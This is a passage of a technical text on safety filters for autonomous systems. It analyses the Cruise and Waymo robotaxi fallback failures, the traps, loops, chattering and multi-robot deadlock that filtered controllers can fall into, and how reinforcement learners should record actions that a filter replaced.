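On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise (2024) released a commissioned investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car braked, but hit the woman at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

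The pull-over was a safety measure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it chose wrongly because it mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. Just before the car hit the woman, the lidar sensors used for this classification had only her raised leg in view. A map error then made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map misplaced that lane's edge. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

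The fallback caused the dragging, because a car that stayed where it was would not have dragged her. It did not cause the first impact. The recall covered 950 units of the driving software, and Cruise said the updated version would have stayed still.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term means only a stable, stopped state, and that nothing guarantees its risk is minimal. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

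Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started pulling over. They could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for them, as Koopman recommends after any detected collision. Even a driver at the wheel takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to figures cited by Exponent, and a car at 10 m/s covers 20 to 30 m in that time. Handing over to a human is therefore a poor fallback while the car is moving, but a reasonable one once it has stopped somewhere safe.

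### Waymo cars in the power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

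SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A Waymo representative had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

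Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car at one broken light. It fails when many cars need help at the same time, even if the software in every car works as intended. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 cars and 30 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every 100 minutes, or at most ten requests a minute across the fleet. The workers can handle 30. In an outage, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes, or 50 requests a minute if the whole fleet is moving. Cars then join the queue faster than they leave it, until only 600 are still moving and 400 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 13 minutes.

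Stalled cars can also trap one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. This may be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo responded with software that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Its product director said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company could increase remote assistance to match demand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* SFCTA reports that Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

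Stopped Waymo cars continued to block traffic after the fix for power failures. In July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events after stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because cars that could not get through flooded streets were causing traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). None of these accounts includes an estimate of how many collisions the cars avoided by stopping, so they show that the fallback caused harm but not that driving on would have been better.

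### Designing a safer fallback

The most basic precaution is to check the fallback against every hazard that the policy has to avoid. A car needs a clear path to pull over, just as it does in ordinary driving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located all pedestrians and cyclists, including any underneath it. The fallback must also work with the information available in an emergency. A fallback that needs an exact position is no use if the filter intervened because the sensors lost track of something.

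Designers can also choose the fallback to suit the situation. Cruise did this, and its car chose wrongly because it had misread the collision. The choice therefore has to allow for a mistaken diagnosis. If p is the probability that someone is under the car, moving is justified only when

p × (harm of dragging a person) < harm of staying in the lane.

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane while waiting for help, the car should pull over only if p, the probability that doing so would drag someone, is below 0.1%. Cruise's software treated any struck object as a pedestrian unless it was a large object or a vehicle, and an estimate of p that low is seldom justified when a car has just hit a pedestrian.

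A third measure is to layer several fallbacks, so that another takes over when the first goes wrong. Layers that use the same faulty information are likely to fail together. In the Cruise crash, a second layer limited the damage because it relied on wheel sensors and not on the object tracking that had caused the first layer's error. The trapped woman's body made one wheel turn out of step with the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact this discrepancy triggered a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

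Engineers need to test the switch between controllers as well as each controller alone. A pull-over can pass every test that starts with a clear road and still fail when it starts with a person under the car. Useful tests start in the states where the fallback will take over and run until the policy has resumed. They include delayed sensor data and some deliberately wrong diagnoses. If the fallback relies on remote staff, the test has to include the whole fleet, because many cars may need help at once. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed help at the same time.

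## How filtered agents get stuck

A filter can also fail without any accident. The safety proof still holds if a car stays parked forever or a robot keeps circling an obstacle and never reaches its goal.

A filter can enforce the rule "never hit the wall" by blocking any action that would break it. It cannot enforce "reach the goal eventually" this way, because no single action breaks that rule. A robot that has waited an hour could still set off in the next minute. Computer scientists call the first rule a safety property and the second a liveness property. Control engineers use different tools for the two. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) contrasts control Lyapunov functions, which guarantee that a system converges to its target, with control barrier functions, which guarantee that it remains in a safe set.

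A filtered agent can fail to finish in four ways:

- It stands still, because the filter cancels all of the motion that the policy proposes.
- It circles, because the filter cancels the motion towards the goal and leaves some sideways motion.
- It switches rapidly between the policy's action and the filter's correction.
- It waits for other robots that are waiting for it.

Penalties for interventions can also make it pay to do nothing, but none of these four failures needs a penalty.

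### A robot stopped by a round obstacle

Suppose a robot moves at whatever velocity u its controller commands. The goal is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at (2, 0). At position x, the policy proposes the velocity −x, which points straight at the goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer. At (4, 0), the policy proposes moving at 4 m/s directly towards the obstacle.

The filter uses a control barrier function that is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge:

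h(x) = ‖x − (2, 0)‖² − 1.

As in the car example, the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh. For this robot dh/dt equals ∇h·u, where the gradient ∇h = 2(x − (2, 0)) points directly away from the obstacle's centre. The filter therefore executes the velocity u that

minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to ∇h·u ≥ −αh.

If the proposed velocity fails the condition, the solution is

u = u_proposed − [(∇h·u_proposed + αh) / ‖∇h‖²] ∇h,

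which removes just enough of the motion towards the obstacle. With α = 1 per second, the filter cuts the robot's speed at (4, 0) from 4 m/s to 0.75 m/s. Five seconds later, the robot is 1 cm from the obstacle and barely moving.

At the edge, (3, 0), h is zero and ∇h is (2, 0), so the condition becomes 2u₁ ≥ 0, which means the robot may not move any further left. The policy outputs (−3, 0), and the nearest allowed velocity is (0, 0). Moving sideways at 1 m/s would also be safe, but it is farther from the policy's output (a squared distance of 10 instead of 9). The robot stays 3 m from its goal as long as the policy's output points straight ahead.

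### When the trap holds

Whether the robot really stays there depends on what happens after a small nudge to one side. At the edge, the filter removes the motion into the obstacle but leaves the motion along it, so the robot slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. If the edge has a radius of curvature R at (3, 0), a point on it y metres to the side has x ≈ 3 − y²/(2R). Its squared distance from the goal is then

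x² + y² ≈ 9 + y²(1 − 3/R).

For the round obstacle, R = 1 and the squared distance to the goal is about 9 − 2y². Any sideways movement brings the robot closer, so it keeps sliding. If it starts 1 mm off the axis, it reaches the side of the obstacle in about 3.8 seconds. Ordinary sensor noise would free it.

If R is greater than 3, moving sideways takes the robot farther from the goal, so it slides back. With a flat wall, a robot pushed 1 m off the axis is back within 5 cm of it after three seconds. A circle with R greater than 3 would cover the goal, so an obstacle needs a flatter front to trap this policy. An oval 2 m deep and 4 m wide, centred at (2, 0), has R = 4 at the front and holds the robot. To escape, the robot would have to move about 1.5 m sideways, although it would never be more than 3.06 m from the goal on the way.

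Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that controllers of this type can create stable traps. Their condition compares the curvature of the obstacle's edge with that of the function V that the controller tries to reduce. In their example, the goal is at the origin, the obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), and V = 3x² + ½y². Even this round obstacle traps the robot, because the controller corrects sideways errors (x) six times as strongly as forward errors (y). Along the edge near the top of the obstacle, V is about 10.1 + 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0, so the robot settles there. With equal weights, V would be about 10.1 − x², and the robot would slide off. A robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, also failed to reach the goal.

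*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general analysis. For a robot that can move in any direction, a point other than the goal is a stopping point exactly when it lies on the edge of the safe set and the unfiltered velocity there points straight out of the set. This condition doesn't depend on α, so a designer cannot remove a stopping point by changing how early the filter intervenes.

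Mestres and colleagues also count the stopping points around a single obstacle in two dimensions. If each one is either stable or an unstable balance point, there is an odd number k of them, with (k + 1)/2 unstable and (k − 1)/2 stable. The round obstacle above has one, which is unstable. The oval has three: the stable one at the front and an unstable one about 1.5 m to each side.

There is always at least one stopping point unless some paths loop forever. The robot has to pass the obstacle on the left or on the right, so a border must separate the starting points that lead left from those that lead right. A robot that starts exactly on this border passes the obstacle on neither side. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the best a designer can therefore hope for with a linear controller is a single unstable stopping point. But Mestres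 and colleagues construct a U-shaped obstacle that creates a stable trap inside the U for every linear controller that would reach the goal without the obstacle. A nonlinear controller might still escape.

These results are about fixed controllers, whereas a learning agent can change the actions it proposes. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that, with a perfect filter, the best policy goes around the obstacle whenever that earns more reward than standing still, but the agent still has to discover the detour. If the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the goal, a robot in front of the oval loses reward for the first 1.5 m of the detour. Small random steps to the left and right mostly cancel out, so the agent may train for a long time without getting past that point.

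### Circling and drifting away

A filtered robot can also keep moving without getting closer to its goal. In a three-dimensional example from Mestres and colleagues, the goal is at the origin and the obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the robot spirals in towards the goal. It is pulled towards the x-axis six times as strongly as along it, and it also turns around the axis. On one ring of the sphere, with a radius of 0.92, the two pulls combine into a velocity that points at the sphere's centre. The filter cancels this velocity but leaves the turning motion, so the robot circles the ring once every 6.3 seconds.

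Changing α does not remove this loop, but a small disturbance pushes the robot off it. If the robot drifts off the ring towards the far side of the sphere, it slides past and reaches the goal, but if it drifts towards the near side, it stops permanently at (3, 0, 0). For systems with only two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough α rules out loops, though it also makes the filter intervene later and more sharply, as in the car example.

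They also show that a filter can make a system's state grow without bound. Suppose p changes at the rate p + q, and the controller can directly change only q. Without a filter, the controller could bring a large p back down by making q very negative, but a filter that keeps q at −1 or above prevents this. Once p exceeds 1, it grows forever whatever the controller does, even though q stays within its limit. Every linear system with fewer controls than state variables has some safe set that causes this. When the obstacle is bounded, however, a large enough α keeps the robot's path bounded too.

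### Getting past an obstacle

Adding a progress condition to the filter would not get the robot moving. Suppose the filter requires V = ½‖x‖² to fall at some minimum rate. At (3, 0), this means moving left, which the safety condition forbids, so no action satisfies both conditions. Designers usually allow violations of the progress condition but penalise them, as in the controller that Reis and colleagues analysed, and the robot then stands still again.

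Measuring progress by the length of the shortest route around the obstacle works better. For the round obstacle, this route is about 3.83 m long from (3, 0), and it gets shorter as soon as the robot moves sideways along the edge. With this measure, the filter needs a map and has to recompute the route whenever something moves.

Reis and colleagues modify V instead. Near the obstacle, their controller rotates V so that its steepest descent never points straight into the edge. They prove that this removes every stopping point on the edge, but not that every path reaches the goal. The proof requires a convex barrier function and enough independent controls to move the state in any direction. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to choose a parameter of the optimisation to remove unwanted stopping points or confine them to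 a small area around the goal.

Designers can also set a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 60 seconds." This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. The filter can then allow only actions that keep the goal reachable in time. This makes the filter specific to one task, so every new goal needs a new safe set. If something blocks the only route, no action passes the check, and the designer has to decide what the robot does then.

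A simpler remedy is to add a sideways push to the proposed velocity while the filter is intervening. A push of 0.2 m/s gets the robot round the oval. In front of a flat wall that extends 2 m to each side, the same push only makes the robot stop 0.2 m further along, because the policy steers it back towards the axis at y m/s when it is y metres away. Getting past the wall would take a push of more than 2 m/s. A sideways push could also drive the robot into a hazard that the filter's model omits, or deeper into a dead end.

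Replanning replaces the distant goal with a series of nearer ones. An intermediate goal at (2, 3) takes the robot around the oval, and from there the straight line to (0, 0) is clear. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) selects intermediate goals within a convex region around the robot that is known to be safe. Its filter always has a solution because zero velocity is always allowed, but for the same reason the filter alone cannot ensure progress. A separate planner has to choose a sequence of goals that leads to the destination, which requires computing time and a reasonably complete map.

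Finally, designers can train the controller with the filter in place. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* did this for a round obstacle with a stable trap on its edge. Some starting points led robots into the trap before training, but all the simulated robots reached the goal afterward. One stopping point apparently remained, but it was unstable. The experiment involved only one obstacle, so it doesn't guarantee that the controller would get past an obstacle of another shape.

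### Rapid switching

Engineers call rapid switching between the policy and the filter "chattering". Suppose a robot is 5 cm from a limit and its policy selects a 10 cm move forward. The filter blocks the move and runs a backup that moves the robot 10 cm back. The robot is now 15 cm from the limit, so the filter allows the next forward step, and the cycle repeats. At ten decisions a second, the robot reverses direction ten times a second.

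Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a small drone. Its controller followed a path that swung 1.5 m to each side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. A standard predictive filter checks that a safe path exists several steps ahead, but minimises only its correction to the next action. Such a filter may let a machine get very close to a limit and then have to make a large correction. In these flights, a wide allowance for model error and a strict speed limit kept the drone well short of the boundary, but it still swung back and forth. The researchers changed the filter to minimise the total correction over the next M steps:

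Σ w(j) ‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², for j = 0 to M − 1,

where π(x_j) is the action that the controller is expected to propose j steps from now, u_j is the filter's planned action, and the weight w(j) = 0.85^j makes later corrections count for less. They flew the drone five times with each setting:

| Filter | Sharpness of changes in the command | Steps corrected, out of 497 | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
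| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 76 | 0.46 m |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 81 | 0.45 m |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 175 | 0.42 m |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 194 | 0.30 m |

With M = 10, the average swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often, because it started correcting earlier. In simulation, each decision also took about 60% longer. The method has to predict what the controller will propose, so it doesn't suit a human pilot, whose future actions the software cannot query.

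Another remedy penalises every rapid change in the command. On the real drone, this was less effective than M = 10, and the filter corrected 299 of the 497 steps. The penalty also alters rapid movements that are safe.

Chattering can become a safety problem. Engineers estimate a model's error from test runs, and if those runs don't include chattering's rapid reversals, the real error may exceed the bound the filter relies on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found chattering in simulation with a very accurate model, so a more accurate model does not eliminate it.

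A policy that trains with the filter can learn to stop proposing actions that the filter has to correct. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained neural-network policies to fly a figure of eight. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 out of 250 in simulation, but only 200 with the filter added. Training with the filter, a penalty for corrections and safe starting positions raised the filtered score to 214 and more than halved the sharpness of the commands. On a real drone, the filtered score rose from 264 to 316 out of 375.

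Much of this improvement did not require the filter during training. Policies that trained without it but lost reward for breaking constraints scored 312 on the real drone, with smoother commands than the filter-trained policies that scored 316. However, they broke constraints on 14% of training steps, compared with 6% for the filter-trained policies. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee smooth motion, because an optimal policy may chatter if chattering does not reduce reward.

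### Robots that block one another

Two identical robots reach a crossing at the same moment. Each has a filter that blocks it from entering while the other might enter, so both stop. They are in mirror-image situations and follow the same rule, so they keep making the same choice. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) distinguishes this deadlock from livelock, in which the robots keep adjusting their motion without making progress. Two people who meet in a corridor and repeatedly step to the same side are in livelock. If each person picks a side at random every time, the chance that they are still blocked after five attempts is 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

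With more robots, the safety conditions can also contradict one another and leave no allowed action. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, reduced these conflicts by changing each robot's share of the work of avoiding each collision. In 320 paired simulations, their method cut the share of control steps with no allowed action from about 50% to 6.2%. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. Neither figure measures how many robots reached their goals. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) presents another filter for groups of robots and leaves handling deadlock to future work.

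A coordination rule can break the tie by giving one robot priority. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) use a central controller that applies the usual penalty for departing from each robot's plan and adds a preference for which robot yields. They prove that the robots cannot all stand still if each robot's own controller would accelerate from rest and at least one robot has priority over all the others. In that case, the command with the lowest penalty for the robot with priority is to move.

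The preference does not fix the order of crossing. In one simulation, the robot with priority broke down 10 m before the crossing, and the other went first. If it had broken down inside the crossing, the other would have stopped safely at the edge and been stuck there. The method also needs a central computer and a wide safety margin. The simulated robots had a radius of 1 m and kept a margin of 4 m, although about 1.4 m is enough to keep two stopped robots from touching when their paths cross at right angles. Rostomyan and colleagues simulated only two robots, but their proof covers any number.

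Sinhmar and colleagues do without a central computer, communication or preset priorities. Each robot has a decision variable z, which makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative. In simplified form,

τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(a·e),

where τ and ρ are positive constants, a is the robot's level of attention, and e is positive if the robot is on course to arrive first and negative if it is on course to arrive second. The term −ρz pulls the robot back to its normal speed. The other term reinforces small differences: a robot that is slightly ahead speeds up, which puts it further ahead and makes e larger. As the conflict becomes urgent, this feedback overcomes the pull towards zero, and the robots settle on an order.

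The proof that this avoids collisions and deadlock assumes that every robot runs the same kind of controller and that changing speed is enough to resolve each conflict. It doesn't cover head-on meetings, where the robots have to replan their paths.

In a crowd, a robot that plans for the worst possible behaviour of everyone nearby may have no safe way to move forward. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to cross a walkway. A person walking at 1.5 m/s could cover 3 m in that time, in any direction, so the robot can set off only when nobody is within 3 m of its route. In a busy station that may never happen, even though most people would make room for it. Designers can have the filter assume that people will give way, which lets the robot move through smaller gaps, but it may then hit someone who doesn't.

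## What the learner records when its action is replaced

The stuck robots in the previous section could learn to propose better actions only if their learning records show which proposals leave them stuck. As in the first braking example, the outcome always comes from the executed action, but the designer decides whether to record the proposed action or the executed one.

### Four ways to record an intervention

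Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning records, which differ only on steps where the filter intervenes:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | What the policy asked for | The reward received |
| Proposed action with penalty | What the policy asked for | The reward received minus a penalty |
| Executed action | What the filter carried out | The reward received |
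| Both | One record for each action | A penalty for the proposed action only |

Whether the learner should record the proposed action or the executed one depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm's update formula assumes that the current policy chose the action, which is true only of the proposed action. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, so it can use the executed action, which caused the outcome.

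Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action. For the blocked proposal, they consider either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. If the agent ranks three actions and the shield rejects all of them, a single step can supply four updates, one for each rejected action and one for the substitute.

### A choice between left and right

Suppose an agent makes one choice and the episode ends. "Left" earns 1. "Right" would earn −100, so the filter always replaces it with "left". The agent uses Q-learning and proposes the action with the higher estimated value, apart from an occasional random choice. Both estimates start at 10, and the penalty, where there is one, is 0.5. After enough episodes, the estimates are:

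| Record | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Proposed action with penalty | 1 | 0.5 | "Left" |
| Executed action | 1 | 10 | "Right" |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | "Left" |

An agent that records its proposals ends up indifferent between the two actions, which is correct while the filter is on because proposing either earns 1. If the agent proposes each action half the time and someone then removes the filter, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average. Any penalty for blocked proposals breaks the tie, but in larger problems it can also change which policy is best.

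An agent that records only executed actions never updates "right", so the estimate stays at 10 and the agent keeps proposing it forever. If both estimates had started at 0, the agent would have settled on "left". Designers sometimes deliberately set starting values high so that the agent will try every action and correct its estimates, but the filter prevents that correction. A neural network has no separate starting value for each action, but it extrapolates its estimate for an unrecorded action from other actions, and that estimate can also be far too high.

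While the filter is on, the false estimate does no harm in the left-right state itself, since the agent ends up taking "left" either way, but it can distort the choice one step earlier. Suppose the agent first chooses between leaving, which earns 5 and ends the episode, and entering the left-right state, which earns nothing by itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is the false 10, so it values entering at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A filter that works perfectly has therefore caused the agent to learn a worse policy, in which it enters every time and earns 1 instead of 5.

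The remedy is to update as Q-learning does with a mask, towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over allowed actions a′ only,

which brings the value of entering back to 0.9. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum in this way so that over-optimistic values cannot spread through actions the shield would never allow. The filter then has to identify the allowed actions in the next state, whereas a filter that replaces actions normally only has to check one.

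Another remedy is to update the blocked actions too, even though the agent never carries them out. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that gave every blocked action a negative reward in their updates learned better than agents that updated only the executed action.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the network which estimates action values should learn from the executed action, and not only from the unsafe proposal. For an on-policy learner, however, the executed action can put the blame in the wrong place. Add a third action to the example, "middle", which is allowed and earns 2. The policy proposes each action a third of the time, so with the filter on it earns 4/3 on average. A simple on-policy learner keeps a numerical preference for each action, and raises or lowers it according to whether the action earned more or less than average. The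 expected changes, before scaling by the learning rate, are:

| Record | "Left" | "Middle" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −1/9 | +2/9 | −1/9 |
| Executed action | −2/9 | +2/9 | 0 |

When the learner records the proposed action, it correctly learns to avoid both actions that earn only 1. When it records the executed action, it attributes the low reward from proposing "right" to "left". It then has no reason to propose "right" less often, except that "middle" becomes more likely relative to it.

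### When many proposals lead to the same action

Under projection, many different proposals can have exactly the same result. This matters most for algorithms that control continuous actions, such as the position of a pedal. They usually train two networks: a critic, which estimates Q(s, a), and the policy, which moves its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the policy π always gives the same action in the same state, the update follows the gradient

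∇J = E[∇_θ π(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a)],

where J is the expected return and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second is how the value changes with the action.

When the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11 m from the wall, the filter allows any acceleration from −5 to 0 m/s², so proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 m/s² all become coasting. Suppose that braking at 2 m/s² would earn the most reward, but the policy currently proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The car would still coast if the policy proposed 0.9 or 1.1 m/s², so ∇_a Q is zero. The policy therefore does not change, although it could earn more reward by proposing a negative acceleration.

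Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If b is a point on the edge of a convex allowed set, and n points straight out of the set at b, then

Q(s, b + ζn) = Q(s, b) for every ζ > 0.

The critic's estimate is flat along every such line. The flat region is even larger under a fixed replacement rule, which substitutes the same action for every blocked proposal, whatever its direction.

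### Corrections for projection

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) explains how three kinds of learner should account for projection.

**Q-learning.** Projecting the action with the highest value can give a poor result, because the nearest allowed action may not be the best one. Suppose a car's value estimates are 10 for driving straight, 3 for a slight left turn and 8 for a hard left turn. If the filter blocks driving straight, projection picks the slight left turn, with a value of 3, over the hard left turn, with a value of 8. Gros and colleagues instead choose the allowed action with the highest value, which amounts to masking. They also consider only allowed next actions in the update. SARSA, a related algorithm that updates towards the value of the next action actually chosen, needs no change if the agent chooses only among allowed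 actions.

**Policies without randomness.** Here the critic can score executed actions, and the gradient has to include the effect of the projection:

∇J = E[∇_θ π(s) · M(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a_exec)].

The matrix M describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. If the active constraints are linear, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions in which the action can still move without leaving the edge. If no constraint is active, M is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Curved constraints add a term:

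M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ,

where H accounts for the curvature.

Suppose an action has two components and the filter requires the first to be at most 1. The filter projects the proposal (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). Along this edge, only the second component can change, so N = (0, 1)ᵀ and M sets the first component of the gradient to zero. If the critic's gradient at the executed action is (−2, 1), the corrected gradient is (0, 1). At a corner where two such edges meet, M is zero and the policy gets no gradient.

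Without M, the gradient is generally biased, meaning it is wrong even when averaged over unlimited data. In the example, it would include the −2, although changing the first component from 3 to 2.9 does not affect what the machine does. However, the −2 would pull the proposal back towards the allowed set, where a better action lies. The corrected gradient accurately gives the effect of such a small change as zero, so correcting the bias does not remove the aliasing.

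**Policies with randomness.** A policy that draws its proposals from a probability distribution causes a different difficulty. Projection puts a positive share of the probability exactly on the edge of the allowed set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary density that the learner could differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the following gradient avoids the problem and is unbiased:

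∇J = E[∇_θ log π(a_proposed | s) · A(s, a_exec)].

The advantage A measures how much better the executed action is than the filtered policy's average in that state. The formula uses the proposed action to calculate probabilities and the executed action to judge the outcome. The results also extend to filters that plan several steps ahead, under some conditions on how the filter picks its plan. Simulations of a small system illustrate the correction for random policies.

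Randomness partly protects the learner from aliasing, because a few proposals fall inside the allowed set and reveal that a better action is available. If the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about 2.3% of its proposals are below 0. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 m/s² lowers that share to about three in 100,000. Policies often become less random during training, so an agent may lose this protection before it has learned to propose allowed actions.

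### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

Designers who use projection can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, it is one more unknown in how the world responds to proposed actions, and the learning algorithm does not change. If it is part of the policy, the critic scores only executed actions, and the gradient passes through the projection and therefore through M. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory and then in simulation.

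The best achievable return is provably the same whether the learner records the action it proposed or the action the filter executed. This is because, for any policy that chooses only allowed actions, there is a policy of proposals that the filter turns into it. For one family of algorithms, which includes the on-policy algorithm A2C, even the updates are identical at every step. These algorithms use random policies and estimate only the value of each state, so their critic does not depend on which action is recorded.

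For deterministic policies, training can produce different final policies depending on whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. A filter in the environment flattens the critic only to the extent that the critic is accurate. A neural network tends to smooth the edge of a plateau, which leaves a slight slope for the policy to follow. A filter in the policy puts exact zeros in M, which approximation error does not remove. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage with the filter in the policy.

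The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each configuration was trained seven times, and each result was tested on ten random seeds. The algorithms were A2C and TD3. TD3 is off-policy, and its policy is deterministic apart from noise added for exploration.

They also tested three remedies based on the squared distance between the two actions,

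w ‖a_proposed − a_exec‖²,

with the weight w set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2:

- With the filter in the environment, they subtracted this amount from the reward.
- With the filter in the policy, they either added it directly to the quantity that the policy's training minimises, which takes only the current step into account, or trained a second critic to predict the total of all future penalties.

The table shows the average return with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it gives the result for the best of the four weights.

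| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse returns on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Both remedies for that arrangement improved returns on every task. On each task, at least one of them matched or beat the reward penalty, according to the researchers' statistical tests.

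The better remedy depended on where the best action lay. The distance term has no effect once a proposal reaches the edge of the allowed set. That suited the obstacle task, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles. The penalty critic can move proposals further inside the set, and it did better on the other three tasks.

These comparisons make the remedies look somewhat better than they are, because the table uses the best weight, chosen after the results were known. Results also varied widely, and most of the standard deviations on the obstacle task were around 20 points. The effect of the reward penalty depended heavily on its weight. On the pendulum, the average return was −13.2 with the smallest weight, −45.5 with the largest, and −11.5 with no penalty.

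With A2C, the two arrangements gave the same results, as the theory predicts, but both were still vulnerable to aliasing. On the pendulum, A2C averaged a return of −177 without a remedy, and the filter still intervened about 170 times per test episode. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25, and the distance term raised it to about −7. On the obstacle task, A2C did best without a remedy.

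Training with the filter in the policy took about 3 to 12 times as long, because at every update the software has to calculate how the projection responds. The increase was smallest on the obstacle task, where the filter only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. Markgraf and colleagues consider putting the filter in the environment a strong default, especially where a suitable penalty is hard to find. Their theory assumes a convex set of allowed actions and does not cover PPO or SAC, two widely used algorithms that modify the basic gradient.

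### How the four records compare in practice

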